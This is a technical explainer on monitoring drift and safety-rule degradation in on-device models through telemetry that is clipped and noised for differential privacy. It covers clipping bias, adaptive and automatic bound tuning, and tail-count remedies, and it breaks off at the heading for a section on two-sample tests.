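# Detecting drift in deployed on-device models from telemetry clipped for differential privacy

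## What is monitored, and the terms of privacy and drift

An on-device model is a machine-learning model that runs on the phone, sensor or other hardware where its inputs arise, rather than on a company's servers. Keyboards, cameras and language-model assistants can all work this way. The company that ships the model, called its operator, needs to know whether it still works after release, because users, their habits and the surrounding software keep changing. Engineers call these changes drift, and they call the measurements that devices send back telemetry. Because telemetry can expose what a person typed or asked, operators cap each device's report and add enough random noise to meet a mathematical standard called differential privacy. The cap and the noise also make a worsening model harder to notice.

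### A fleet of phones

Consider an assistant that answers questions and summarises messages on a large fleet of phones. Under its safety rule, a small classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the phone blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold that the operator chose before release. If 1% of requests are harmful, and the rule blocks 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, the phones block 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.89% of all requests.

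The operator can count blocked requests but not how many were blocked wrongly, because that requires knowing which requests were harmless, and the requests stay on the phones. Accuracy is hard to measure for the same reason, since scoring an answer requires the correct answer (the label). *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of model monitoring, lists delayed or partial labels among the field's standing problems. Monitoring then has to rely on proxy signals. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed model gives no error message when its accuracy decays.

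Something close to this example has happened with Apple's on-device language model. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of an app that uses the model reports that after users complained, a test request that had worked a couple of weeks earlier failed with a guardrail error. The developer dated the trouble to around the releases of iOS 26.5 and macOS 26.5. This account alone isn't enough to tell whether the guardrail, the model or something else had changed. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a tester found that one beta release blocked "What is the capital of France?" but answered the same question about Gondor, and that the next beta answered both. An Apple employee asked developers in that thread to send in wrongly blocked prompts to help find blind spots in the company's guardrail evaluations.

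Telemetry is the systematic alternative to complaints. A phone in the example fleet could report:

- its confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigned to its chosen output, averaged over a day;
- the output class, such as answer, summary or refusal;
- rule firings, the number of requests that the safety rule blocked;
- user corrections, meaning how often the user edited, retried or rejected an output;
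- the version of the model, the rule and the operating system that produced the other numbers.

Vinjam and Narukulla (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose that devices running language models add noise to operational signals before sending them, so that a provider can learn how the fleet is running without seeing any query. The design is untested.

### Three ways for the world to change

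If X is an input and Y is its correct answer, their joint probability is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. Any drift in the data must change at least one of these two factors.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters keep using the same methods. On the phones, users ask more homework questions when a school term starts, but the correct answer to each question stays the same.

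In label shift, the mix of correct answers, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which more patients have the disease but the disease causes the same symptoms. An increase in harmful requests that resemble earlier ones would be a label shift for the safety rule. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. In the pandemic, a given set of symptoms becomes stronger evidence of the disease. Label shift usually also changes P(X), which makes the shift visible in the inputs.

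Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. The same medical survey cites certain cloudy patterns in chest X-rays that radiologists would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. For the assistant, an election can change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" even though the wording of the question stays the same.

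Authors define "concept drift" differently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use it for any change over time in the distribution that generates the data. They note that many writers call a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. They also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. Abrupt drift happens at one moment, incremental drift changes the distribution smoothly, gradual drift mixes old and new data in changing proportions, and reoccurring drift brings back an old distribution, as with seasonal changes. Drift from a software update that reaches phones over several weeks is abrupt on each phone and gradual across the fleet, which is a good reason to report the version number.

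The narrow sense of concept drift matters most for monitoring, because no calculation on the inputs alone can reveal a change in P(Y|X) when P(X) stays the same. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls such a change unidentifiable without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains and found that pure concept drift moved none of its proxy metrics in any time window. This result is expected, since a function of unchanged inputs returns unchanged values. With the version held fixed, confidence, output class and rule firings depend on the input alone, so the election does not change them. Of the five signals, only user corrections carry any information about Y, and they come from the minority of users who notice an error and fix it.

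The limit is less strict if the operator assumes that P(X|Y) has stayed the same. The model's own outputs are then a suitable statistic for detecting label shift, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* also explains.

Conversely, many shifts do no harm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) treats telling harmful shifts from harmless ones as the main obstacle to knowing when to retrain. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website whose logs suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. The cause may be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless; a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining; or a broken data pipeline, which calls for repair. The statistical alert is the same in all three cases. A regression is a real worsening that monitoring ought to catch, and drift is at best evidence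 of one.

### When the safety rule changes

Safety-rule degradation is a change after release in how often a safety rule blocks harmful or harmless cases. Any of the shifts above can cause it, and so can a model update, even if the world has not changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study a rule that reads a language model's internal activations and flags a prompt when a score reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold is set so that the rule flags 1% of harmless prompts. The operator then updates the model but not the rule. If the new model's activations raise every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim say that the rule "fails closed" when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that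 share falls to half or less.

An operator that sees only the total block rate cannot easily tell these cases apart. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests that the rule blocks, and f the share of harmless ones that it blocks. The block rate is

b = q·r + (1 − q)·f

With the numbers above, b is 1.89%. It rises to 2.88% if f doubles to 2%, but also if the rule works as before and harmful requests grow from 1% to about 2.1% of traffic. If the rule starts to miss half of the harmful requests it used to catch, so that r drops from 90% to 45%, b falls only to 1.44%. This fault is more dangerous than the rise in f, but it changes b less because harmful requests are rare.

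### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, introduced the definition that most private telemetry now follows. Take two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

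Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The original definition had δ = 0. Later work added δ as a small allowance for outcomes that break this bound, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

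Differential privacy protects individuals while still allowing an analyst to learn facts about the population. A private study may show that smoking and lung disease go together, and a reader may then conclude that Alice, a known smoker, is at risk. Dwork and colleagues stress that the reader would have concluded this with or without Alice's data. Monitoring depends on this distinction, because the operator may learn that the rule has begun to block twice as many requests while learning almost nothing about whether it blocked Alice's requests.

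The privacy unit defines precisely what counts as "one person's data". It can be one upload, one device's data for a day, or all the data a person ever contributes. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which the unit is a single device upload. A phone that uploads every day therefore contributes many units, and the stated ε does not bound what a month of its uploads reveals together.

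Basic composition bounds the privacy loss from several releases that draw on the same data by adding up their ε values and their δ values. A daily report at ε = 0.1 adds up to ε = 36.5 over 365 days, where the factor e^ε is in the quadrillions and the guarantee is useless. Tighter theorems give lower bounds on the total when there are many small releases. With an extra δ of one in a million, the standard improved bound for the same year is about 14. The ε values of separate signals also add up, so a phone that contributes to five unrelated counts at ε each has a total of 5ε. Mutually exclusive categories are an exception. If each phone reports exactly one output class, adding or removing a phone changes only one category's count, so the total for the whole table is ε.

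The operator also benefits from closure under post-processing, which means that no calculation on an already private result can weaken its privacy guarantee unless the calculation uses the raw data again.

### Two ways to add noise

How much noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest amount by which one privacy unit can change it:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbours D and D′

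The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) + Z, where Z is noise with density proportional to e^(−ε|z|/Δ). The noise has scale Δ/ε and standard deviation √2·Δ/ε. For any output, the ratio of its densities under D and D′ is at most e^(ε·|f(D) − f(D′)|/Δ). Since |f(D) − f(D′)| is at most Δ, this ratio is at most e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

Suppose the operator wants to count the phones on which the rule fired at least once today. One phone changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 phones, regardless of the size of the fleet, and it exceeds 3 phones in either direction on about one day in twenty.

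Randomised response puts the noise on the phone instead. Social scientists devised the method for surveys on embarrassing subjects: the respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails, and on heads flips again and lets the second coin choose the answer. A "yes" then proves little about anyone. Feldman, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics*, give the general form. A device holding a yes-or-no bit sends the true bit with probability

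p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite bit otherwise. The two coins correspond to p = 3/4, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

The operator can undo the distortion on average, though never for one phone. If S of n phones hold a true "yes", the expected number of reported ones is p·S + (1 − p)·(n − S). Solving for S gives an unbiased estimate:

Ŝ = (reported ones − n·(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The estimated count has a standard deviation from the noise alone of √(n·p·(1 − p)) / (2p − 1). With 10,000 phones and ε = 1, p is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 96 phones, compared with 1.4 for the Laplace mechanism on a server. If the rule normally fires on 500 of those phones, a doubling to 1,000 would be clear in a single day, but a rise to 550 could not be distinguished from the noise. With a million phones, the standard deviation grows to 960 and the normal count to 50,000, so the relative error falls from 19% to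 2%.

Unlike a yes-or-no bit, a phone's number of blocked requests has no built-in limit, so operators clip it by replacing any value above a clipping bound C with C. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* also calls this clamping. The scale of the noise must match the largest difference that one unit can make, which has no limit if reports are unbounded. Once every report lies between 0 and C, one report changes the sum by at most C, so Laplace noise of scale C/ε is enough. A low C keeps the noise small but biases the result by cutting off the long tail of unusual devices. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) observes that the most interesting behaviour may lie in that tail.

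### Who sees the raw report

The error rises from 1.4 phones to 96 when the operator is not trusted with raw data. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency, compares the central and local models. In the central model, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and adds noise once, to the result. This allows the least noise, but differential privacy protects only the output, so an intruder on that server can see all the raw data. In the local model, each device adds noise to its data before sending it, so an intruder on the server finds only noisy data.

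| Arrangement | Where the noise enters | Who can see one phone's raw report | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local privacy | On the phone | Nobody beyond the phone | The phone's own software |
| Central privacy | On the server, after aggregation | The operator | The operator's honesty and security |
| Secure aggregation with noise | In small portions on the phones, or on the total | Nobody, unless the parties collude | That the parties do not collude |
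| Trusted hardware | Inside a protected processor, after aggregation | Only approved code in that processor | The chip maker, and the processor's resistance to leaks |

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols in which devices or servers hold pieces of each report and can jointly recover only the total. That total is not differentially private. Cheu and colleagues point out that an operator could fill the protocol with fake devices, subtract their known contributions, and recover the rest. One remedy is for each phone to add a little noise, so that the total contains about as much noise as a central server would have added. NIST warns that secure computation is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, though it is improving. NIST also describes a compromise called shuffling, in which partly trusted intermediaries mix batches of lightly noised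 reports. Shuffling needs less noise than the local model but more than the central one.

Trusted hardware is meant to give the accuracy of central differential privacy without a trusted operator. In the design of Cheu and colleagues, a phone encrypts its upload and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it and the values of ε and δ they must apply. A key service, itself inside a protected processor, releases decryption keys only to those programs, and outsiders can inspect the code and a public log of the policies. The operator can tune the clipping bound C, because the policy does not fix it and the privacy proof requires only that the program enforce some bound and match the noise to it. The length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory access may all leak information, which the design does not yet prevent. *Toward provably private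 learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of hardware to training models rather than monitoring them.

All four arrangements concern data that leaves the phone, so a person who later picks up a shared device could still read the counts it has not yet sent. Feldman and colleagues prove that hiding these counts with noise alone multiplies the error by about √T over T time steps, while encrypting them on the device avoids this increase.

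### From device to alarm

Private monitoring of the example fleet runs through six steps:

1. Device. Each phone measures something, such as x, the number of requests that the rule blocked today.
2. Clip. The phone, or the protected program that receives its report, replaces x with the smaller of x and C.
3. Noise. Under local privacy each phone randomises its own report.
4. Aggregate. A server adds the reports together. Under central privacy the noise enters here, once, after the sum.
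5. Statistic. The operator turns the released total into a number to watch, for instance today's average minus the average in the weeks after release.
6. Alarm. The operator investigates when that number reaches the alarm threshold.

The alarm threshold is separate from the safety rule's own threshold, which applies to single requests on the phone. A false alarm occurs when noise or ordinary daily variation pushes the statistic past the alarm threshold although nothing has changed. A missed regression is a real worsening that raises no alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed regressions more likely. Because the operator tests every day, even rare false alarms accumulate (the average run length measures how long it takes for one to occur). An alarm about a harmless shift is neither kind of error, because something did change, but an engineer still has to spend time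 investigating it.

Clipping and noise can each hide a regression. If the rule starts blocking hundreds more requests on a few phones whose counts were already at the clipping bound, their reports do not change. If it blocks one more request on one phone in a hundred, the reports change, but the noise may hide the difference. The operator can adjust the alarm threshold at any time, even for results already released, because post-processing uses no privacy budget. Reprocessing the same raw reports with a different clipping bound C is a new release and uses more of the budget.

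## Theory of clipping a reported average

The clipping bound C affects how far a released average may lie from the true one. Most of the theory is about estimating a single day's average accurately. Drift detection compares averages across days, and a bound that works well for estimating a single day's average can fail for this comparison.

### Bias and noise

Suppose that each of n devices reports one number x_i, such as how many requests the safety rule blocked today, and that n is public. The clipped-mean estimator under central privacy is

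M = (1/n) · Σ min(x_i, C) + Z

Here Z is Laplace noise of scale C/(nε), the scale for a clipped sum divided by n.

Laplace noise averages to zero. As *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) points out, this leaves clipping as the only step that can bias the result. The clipped average is too low by the average excess above C:

bias = (1/n) · Σ max(x_i − C, 0)

If C is 4, a device that reports 10 adds 6/n to the bias, and a device that reports 4 or less adds nothing. The noise has an average size of C/(nε), so the expected error is at most

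E(C) = (1/n) · Σ max(x_i − C, 0) + C/(nε)

In a fleet of n devices, raising the clipping bound C by a small step h reduces the bias by h/n for every device whose value exceeds C, but increases the noise by h/(nε). The two effects cancel when 1/ε devices lie above C. The best bound therefore clips about one device at ε = 1 and about ten at ε = 0.1, regardless of fleet size.

*Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) began the study of this trade-off for limits on how much data one user may contribute. Choosing a better estimator cannot remove the trade-off entirely. The trilemma paper proves a lower bound on the mean squared error of any private estimator whose bias stays below a given level, so an operator who wants very little bias must accept more error or weaker privacy.

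### Which quantile is best

*Instance-optimal Mean Estimation Under Differential Privacy* (Huang, Liang and Yi, 2021) derives the best clipping bound C for vectors of d numbers with Gaussian noise. It measures privacy with a parameter ρ, from a variant of differential privacy in which a pure ε guarantee implies ρ = ε²/2. The best C is the (n − √(2d/ρ))-th smallest vector length in the data. For a single number at ρ = 0.5, which corresponds to ε = 1, this means clipping the top two devices. The answer is two rather than one mainly because vectors can point in opposite directions, which doubles the sensitivity.

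Under local privacy, the noise in the average grows by a factor of √n, so the best bound drops to the (n − √(2dn/ρ))-th smallest length. With the same ρ and d = 1, this bound clips 200 devices out of 10,000, or 2,000 out of a million.

The operator cannot look up this quantile directly, because it depends on private data. Huang and colleagues use a quarter of the privacy budget to find it by binary search. At each step the server makes a noisy count of the devices below the midpoint of the remaining range, then keeps the half that should contain the quantile.

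A similar rule holds when the operator wants d counts at once, such as blocked requests in d categories. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) shows that with Laplace noise the operator can set C to the ⌈d/ε⌉-th largest of the users' total contributions. The expected error is then at most twice that of the best possible C on the same data. This guarantee holds for any data distribution, but the comparison covers only methods that clip and add noise.

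Liu and colleagues also tested fixed quantiles, using a related method that does not need the list of categories in advance. On counts of 1,000 words in a collection of tweets, the best C gave a relative error of 12.5%, and a privately chosen C gave 14.8%. Clipping at the 90th percentile gave 27%, and clipping at the median gave 59%, even though they computed both quantiles without privacy noise. Clipping at a high percentile can still cut off a large share of the total when a few users contribute most of it.

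### Devices that send many reports

If the privacy unit is a person rather than one upload, C must limit everything that the person sends. Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy*, study n people who each hold m measurements from the same distribution. Their method averages each person's measurements, makes a rough private estimate of the centre, clips every personal average to a range around that centre, and adds noise to the overall average. If the measurements have a spread of about 1, the number of people needed for an error of at most α is, up to logarithmic factors,

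n ≈ 1/(α²·m) + 1/(α·√m·ε) + 1/(α^(k/(k−1))·m·ε) + 1/ε

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the noise. An average of m measurements varies by only about 1/√m, so the clipping range can be narrow. The third comes from heavy tails and shrinks as k, the order of the highest moment known to be bounded, increases. The last term remains however much data each person has. Going from 1 to 100 measurements per person divides the second term by 10 and the first and third by 100.

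The benefit of averaging before clipping depends on everyone's data coming from one distribution, but phones in a real fleet differ persistently. If one owner triggers the safety rule ten times a day and most owners trigger it twice, averaging over 100 days does not bring the first owner's phone closer to the rest, and a narrow clipping range would still clip its average.

Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, drop that assumption and allow people to send different numbers of reports. They look for the clipping rule with the smallest worst-case error over all datasets whose values lie between 0 and a known maximum U. They again measure error as a bias plus a noise term. A person who sends m reports can contribute a total of at most U·m. Let T be the ⌈2/ε⌉-th largest of these maximum totals. The best rule leaves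 reports unchanged for people whose maximum total is at most T, and clips each report from anyone else to an interval of width T/m centred on U/2.

This rule can hide drift. If confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, a phone sends 100 reports, and T = 10, the rule clips each of that phone's scores to the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. When the phone's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, every report is 0.55 both before and after. The damage is limited because the rule affects few phones (at most 19 when ε = 0.1), but these are the most active ones. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proposes a smooth limit in place of a hard cap on the number of reports per user.

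### Adaptive quantile clipping

An operator often has no good first guess for C, and the right value may change. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, devised a method that follows a chosen quantile γ over many rounds. They built it for training models across devices, where C limits the size of each device's update to the model. The same steps work for a reported number:

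1. The server sends the current C to a sample of devices.
2. Each device returns its clipped value and one extra bit, which is 1 if the value was at or below C and 0 if it was above.
3. The server averages the bits and adds Gaussian noise, which gives a private estimate b of the unclipped share.
4. The server replaces C with C · exp(−η·(b − γ)), where η sets the speed.

The bound C grows when too many devices are above it, which makes b less than γ, and shrinks when too few are. The method recovers quickly from a first guess that is wrong by orders of magnitude, because each step multiplies C rather than adding to it. With η = 0.2 and the median as the target, C grows by about 10% a round while every device is above it, and Andrew and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise takes about 25 rounds. They advise starting low, because a C that starts too high adds a lot of noise in the first rounds.

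Reporting the extra bit uses little of the privacy budget. The recommended noise gives the estimated share a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 devices per round, Andrew and colleagues calculate that keeping the same overall guarantee takes only 0.5% more noise on the model updates. However, even if the data never change, a typical error of 5 percentage points in the share moves C up or down by about 1% in a round.

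In their experiments, clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed bound on five of six training tasks. That result does not carry over to telemetry. A training server can compensate for shortened updates by taking larger steps, but in telemetry the size of the average is the quantity being measured. Huang and colleagues note that the median is not the best bound for estimating a mean.

More data does not remove this bias. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, prove convergence bounds for training with an error term that remains at any fixed quantile, however small the training steps. They also give a simple example in which training settles away from the true optimum. A reported average also stays biased as the fleet grows, because the noise shrinks towards zero but a bound at the 83rd percentile still clips 17% of the devices. The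 remedy for training is a schedule that changes the quantile and the step size over time, which Shulgin (2026) develops further in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*. In the 2024 version, the quantile rises towards 100%. A monitoring system that copied that version would keep raising C, and its reported average would rise even if the fleet never changed.

### Automatic tuning at Google

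The Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe, which processes uploads inside protected hardware, has up to four bounds to set because an upload can contain several numbers at once. Suppose a phone reports 3 blocked requests about medicine and 4 about weapons:

- The number of groups is how many categories the phone contributes to, here 2.
- The L∞ bound limits the largest count in any one category, here 4.
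- The L1 bound limits the total over all categories, here 7.
- The L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of squares, here 5.

If the operator lists the categories in advance, a query needs only the L1 bound, the L2 bound, or the first two bounds together. If the categories are unknown, the system needs the first two bounds to find them privately.

Analysts who cannot see the data rarely know good bounds, so the system tunes any they leave out. It first splits the uploads at random into a small tuning sample and a main sample. On the tuning sample, it privately estimates the 83rd percentile of the relevant quantity by moving up a grid of candidate values, in steps of 0.1 at first and 1% later, and taking a noisy count of the uploads below each one. The search stops when the count passes 83% of the sample size, also with noise added. The system then applies the bound to the main sample,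 adds the usual noise, and releases both the result and the bound. Since no upload appears in both samples, the whole procedure has the same ε and δ as a single query.

The design is meant to give a 90% chance that the tuned value lies between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles of the whole population. Tuning one bound at ε = 1 takes a sample of about 5,000 uploads, according to the formulas of Cheu and colleagues. They chose the 83rd percentile because it roughly minimises this number when there is one bound to tune. The choice is unrelated to the 1/ε rule for an accurate average or to drift detection.

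The tuning needs noise even though it produces only a setting, as an attack by Cheu and colleagues shows. Alice's upload belongs either to the group "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that belong only to "normal" and 17 that belong to both. When the uploads are sorted by number of groups, Alice's is exactly at the 83rd percentile, so calculating that percentile without noise would return 1 if her upload belongs only to "normal" and 2 if it belongs to both. Hiding the tuned bound would not fix this, because the noise in the final result is proportional to it. An attacker who knows the other 99 uploads can subtract their contributions and test which of the two noise levels fits better.

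### Correcting the bias afterwards

If the operator knows something about the data's distribution, it can estimate how much clipping changed the average and correct for it. Liu and colleagues do this for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. They calculate the average that clipping at C would produce for each possible rate λ, then choose the λ whose clipped average matches the released one. Each user may have a different rate. The correction uses no privacy budget because it is post-processing.

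*Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact correction under local privacy for a different kind of data. Each device holds a list of d entries, of which exactly m are +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The list might record which categories of request the safety rule blocked that day. The server sends each device a random plus or minus sign for every entry. The device multiplies each entry by its sign, sums the results, clips the sum to the range from −R to R, adds noise and returns the result. To estimate an entry's mean, the server multiplies each device's reply by the sign it sent that device for that entry, then averages over all devices.

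Because the signs are random, a device's other entries push its sum up and down equally often. Clipping therefore shrinks the estimate for every entry by the same factor, which depends only on m and R. With m = 4 and R = 2, clipping leaves three quarters of the true value on average, so the server multiplies the estimate by 4/3 to correct it. This correction removes the bias caused by a small R, which Zhao and colleagues wanted mainly to limit the harm that fake devices could do. It also multiplies the noise, so R cannot be too small, and a value near √m works well.

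This correction is an advance for detecting drift in how common each category is, because a change passes through at full size. It does not help with drift in the size of counts, because it needs entries of −1, 0 or 1. Fractions between −1 and 1 require either random rounding or a return to the usual trade-off. Every device must also have the same number of items, m. Devices with fewer items can pad their lists, but the bias returns if the numbers differ so much that the operator has to shorten long lists. Zhao and colleagues leave that case open.

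### How clipping hides or invents drift

A constructed fleet illustrates how clipping affects monitoring. On a normal day, the safety rule blocks 2 requests on each of 95% of the phones and 10 on each of the other 5%, the heavy users. The true mean is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4. With a clipping bound of C = 4, the clipped mean is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.1. The table shows what happens, without noise, when the fleet or the bound changes.

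| Situation | C | True mean | Clipped mean | Phones above C | Phones above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5% | 0% |
| Heavy users rise from 10 to 30 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Heavy users grow to 10% of phones | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 10% | 0% |
| Same data, higher bound | 6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 5% | 0% |
| Same data, bound at the 83rd percentile | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5% | 0% |

When the heavy users' values rise from 10 to 30, the true mean rises by more than 40%, from 2.4 to 3.4, but the clipped mean stays at 2.1. Every phone sends the same clipped report as before, so no statistical test or correction based on these reports can detect the change, however large the fleet. The Poisson method, for example, gives a corrected mean of about 2.21 on both days.

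When the heavy users instead double in number, the true mean rises by 0.4 but the clipped mean rises by only 0.1. Each new heavy user goes from 2 to 10, but their clipped report goes only from 2 to 4, a quarter of the change. Raising C from 4 to 6 on unchanged data produces the same clipped mean of 2.2. An operator who looks only at the average therefore cannot tell a real doubling of heavy users from their own change to C.

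One identity explains all of these cases. For counts that are not negative,

clipped mean = ∫ P(x > t) dt, for t from 0 to C

The clipped mean thus depends only on the share of phones above each level up to C. By the same identity, a small increase in C raises the clipped mean by the increase times the share of phones above C, which here is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

The clipping bound that best estimates the current average can still hide drift. With 10,000 phones and ε = 1 under central privacy, the 1/ε rule sets C to 10, the highest value in the current data. Clipping then adds no bias, and the noise has an average size of 0.001. If the number of heavy users doubles, the reported average reflects the full change. But if heavy users' values rise from 10 to 30, the clipped average stays the same, because every value above 10 is clipped to 10.

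Monitoring needs a clipping bound C above that level. Under central privacy, raising the bound adds little noise. With C = 30, the average size of the noise is 0.003, and the whole rise of 1.0 is visible. Under local privacy, each of the 10,000 phones adds Laplace noise, which gives the average a standard deviation of 0.14 at C = 10 and 0.42 at C = 30. At C = 30, the same rise is only about two and a half times the standard deviation of a single day's noise.

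Automatic bounds can also hide or exaggerate changes in the mean. In this fleet the 83rd percentile is 2, as is every other percentile up to the 95th. Google's tuning would therefore settle near C = 2, where every phone reports 2 and the heavy users no longer raise the average. If their share grew past 17%, the tuned bound would rise to about 10. An increase from 16% to 18% of phones would raise the true mean from 3.28 to 3.44, but the reported mean would rise from 2 to 3.44, nine times the real change.

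Under adaptive clipping, the reported average moves more smoothly, which can make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose the target is the 97th percentile and C has settled near 10 when the heavy users' values jump to 30. The unclipped share falls to 95%, only 2 points below the target, so C grows by a factor of exp(0.2 × 0.02), or 0.4%, per round and takes about 275 rounds to reach 30. With one round a day, an overnight regression would appear as a gradual trend lasting nine months. During that time C is more informative than the average because it keeps climbing, but an alarm based only on the average would not use it.

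### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to freeze C while comparing two periods. Keeping it at 4 removes the false rise of 0.1. Google's system allows this because it tunes only the bounds the analyst has not supplied. However, freezing does not reveal the rise from 10 to 30, and a bound frozen for too long hides more and more changes.

Official wage statistics are one example of this. The main US household survey records wages only up to a cap to protect confidentiality, though it does not use differential privacy for this. The Los Angeles Times, in *Income inequality is rising so fast, data can’t keep up* (2019), reported that the cap had not changed for 20 years while top wages grew faster than the rest. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Stagnant top-code thresholds threaten data reliability for the highest earners*, says this makes changes in top-end wages increasingly hard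 to report accurately.

The operator therefore needs to change a frozen bound occasionally and deliberately. To do this, the operator can split the fleet at random for a few days and use the old bound on one half and the new bound on the other. Apart from noise and chance differences between the halves, the difference between the two averages is the effect of changing the bound, and the operator can subtract it from later comparisons. Each phone still contributes to only one average, so its privacy loss does not grow, but each average has twice as much noise because it covers half as many phones.

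Reporting the share of phones whose counts are clipped helps separate real drift from a change in the clipping bound C. Each phone sends one more bit, which records whether its count exceeded C. The clipped share rises from 5% to 10% when the number of heavy users doubles, but stays at 5% when C moves from 4 to 6. The share also limits how much of a rise in the average the new bound can have caused. That amount is at least the increase in C times the share above the new bound, and at most the increase times the share above the old one. Here both limits are 0.1, so the change in C accounts for the whole rise. Adaptive clipping already collects this bit, but it adjusts C to hold the share near a target, so the operator has to watch the share and C together.

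The clipped share does not show the rise from 10 to 30, because the same 5% of phones are above the bound on both days. Detecting the rise requires information about how far above the bound they are. Larrimore, an economist at Cornell University, notes that the Census Bureau has supplied such information for the US survey since 1996, by giving the average of the capped incomes for at least some sources of income. A private system cannot copy this directly, because the average of the tail has unbounded sensitivity and would need its own clipping bound.

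Tail counts avoid this difficulty. Each phone reports whether its count exceeds a few fixed levels, such as 4, 8 and 16, and a yes-or-no answer needs no clipping. In the example, when the heavy users' counts rise to 30, the share of phones above 16 goes from 0% to 5%, or 500 of the 10,000 phones. Under central privacy, the totals need less noise if each phone instead reports which of the ranges 0–4, 5–8, 9–16 and 17 or more contains its count, because changing one phone's report then alters at most two totals, however many ranges there are. If the operator uses half of a privacy budget of ε = 1 for these totals and half for the average, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 6 phones, so an increase of 500 is easy to detect.

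Local privacy makes the same change much harder to detect. If randomised response at ε = 0.5 is used only to ask whether the count exceeds 16, the standard deviation is 198 phones, so a change of 500 phones is about 2.5 standard deviations. Asking about more levels would divide the privacy budget further. In a fleet of a million phones, the change is 50,000 and the standard deviation about 2,000, so the budget could be split among several questions. All counts above the highest level are still grouped together, so a rise from 30 to 300 would not alter the share above 16. Under central privacy, levels that double each time can fix this with few additions, since seven more, from 32 to 2,048, would cover counts more than a hundred times as high.

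## Theory of private tests for a shift in inputs

An average can stay the same while the inputs behind it change. If half of the phones' confidence scores rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the mean does not move, even though the model is handling a different mix of requests. The operator has to compare whole distributions to catch such a change, and the standard tool is a two-sample test.

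### The parts of a two-sample test

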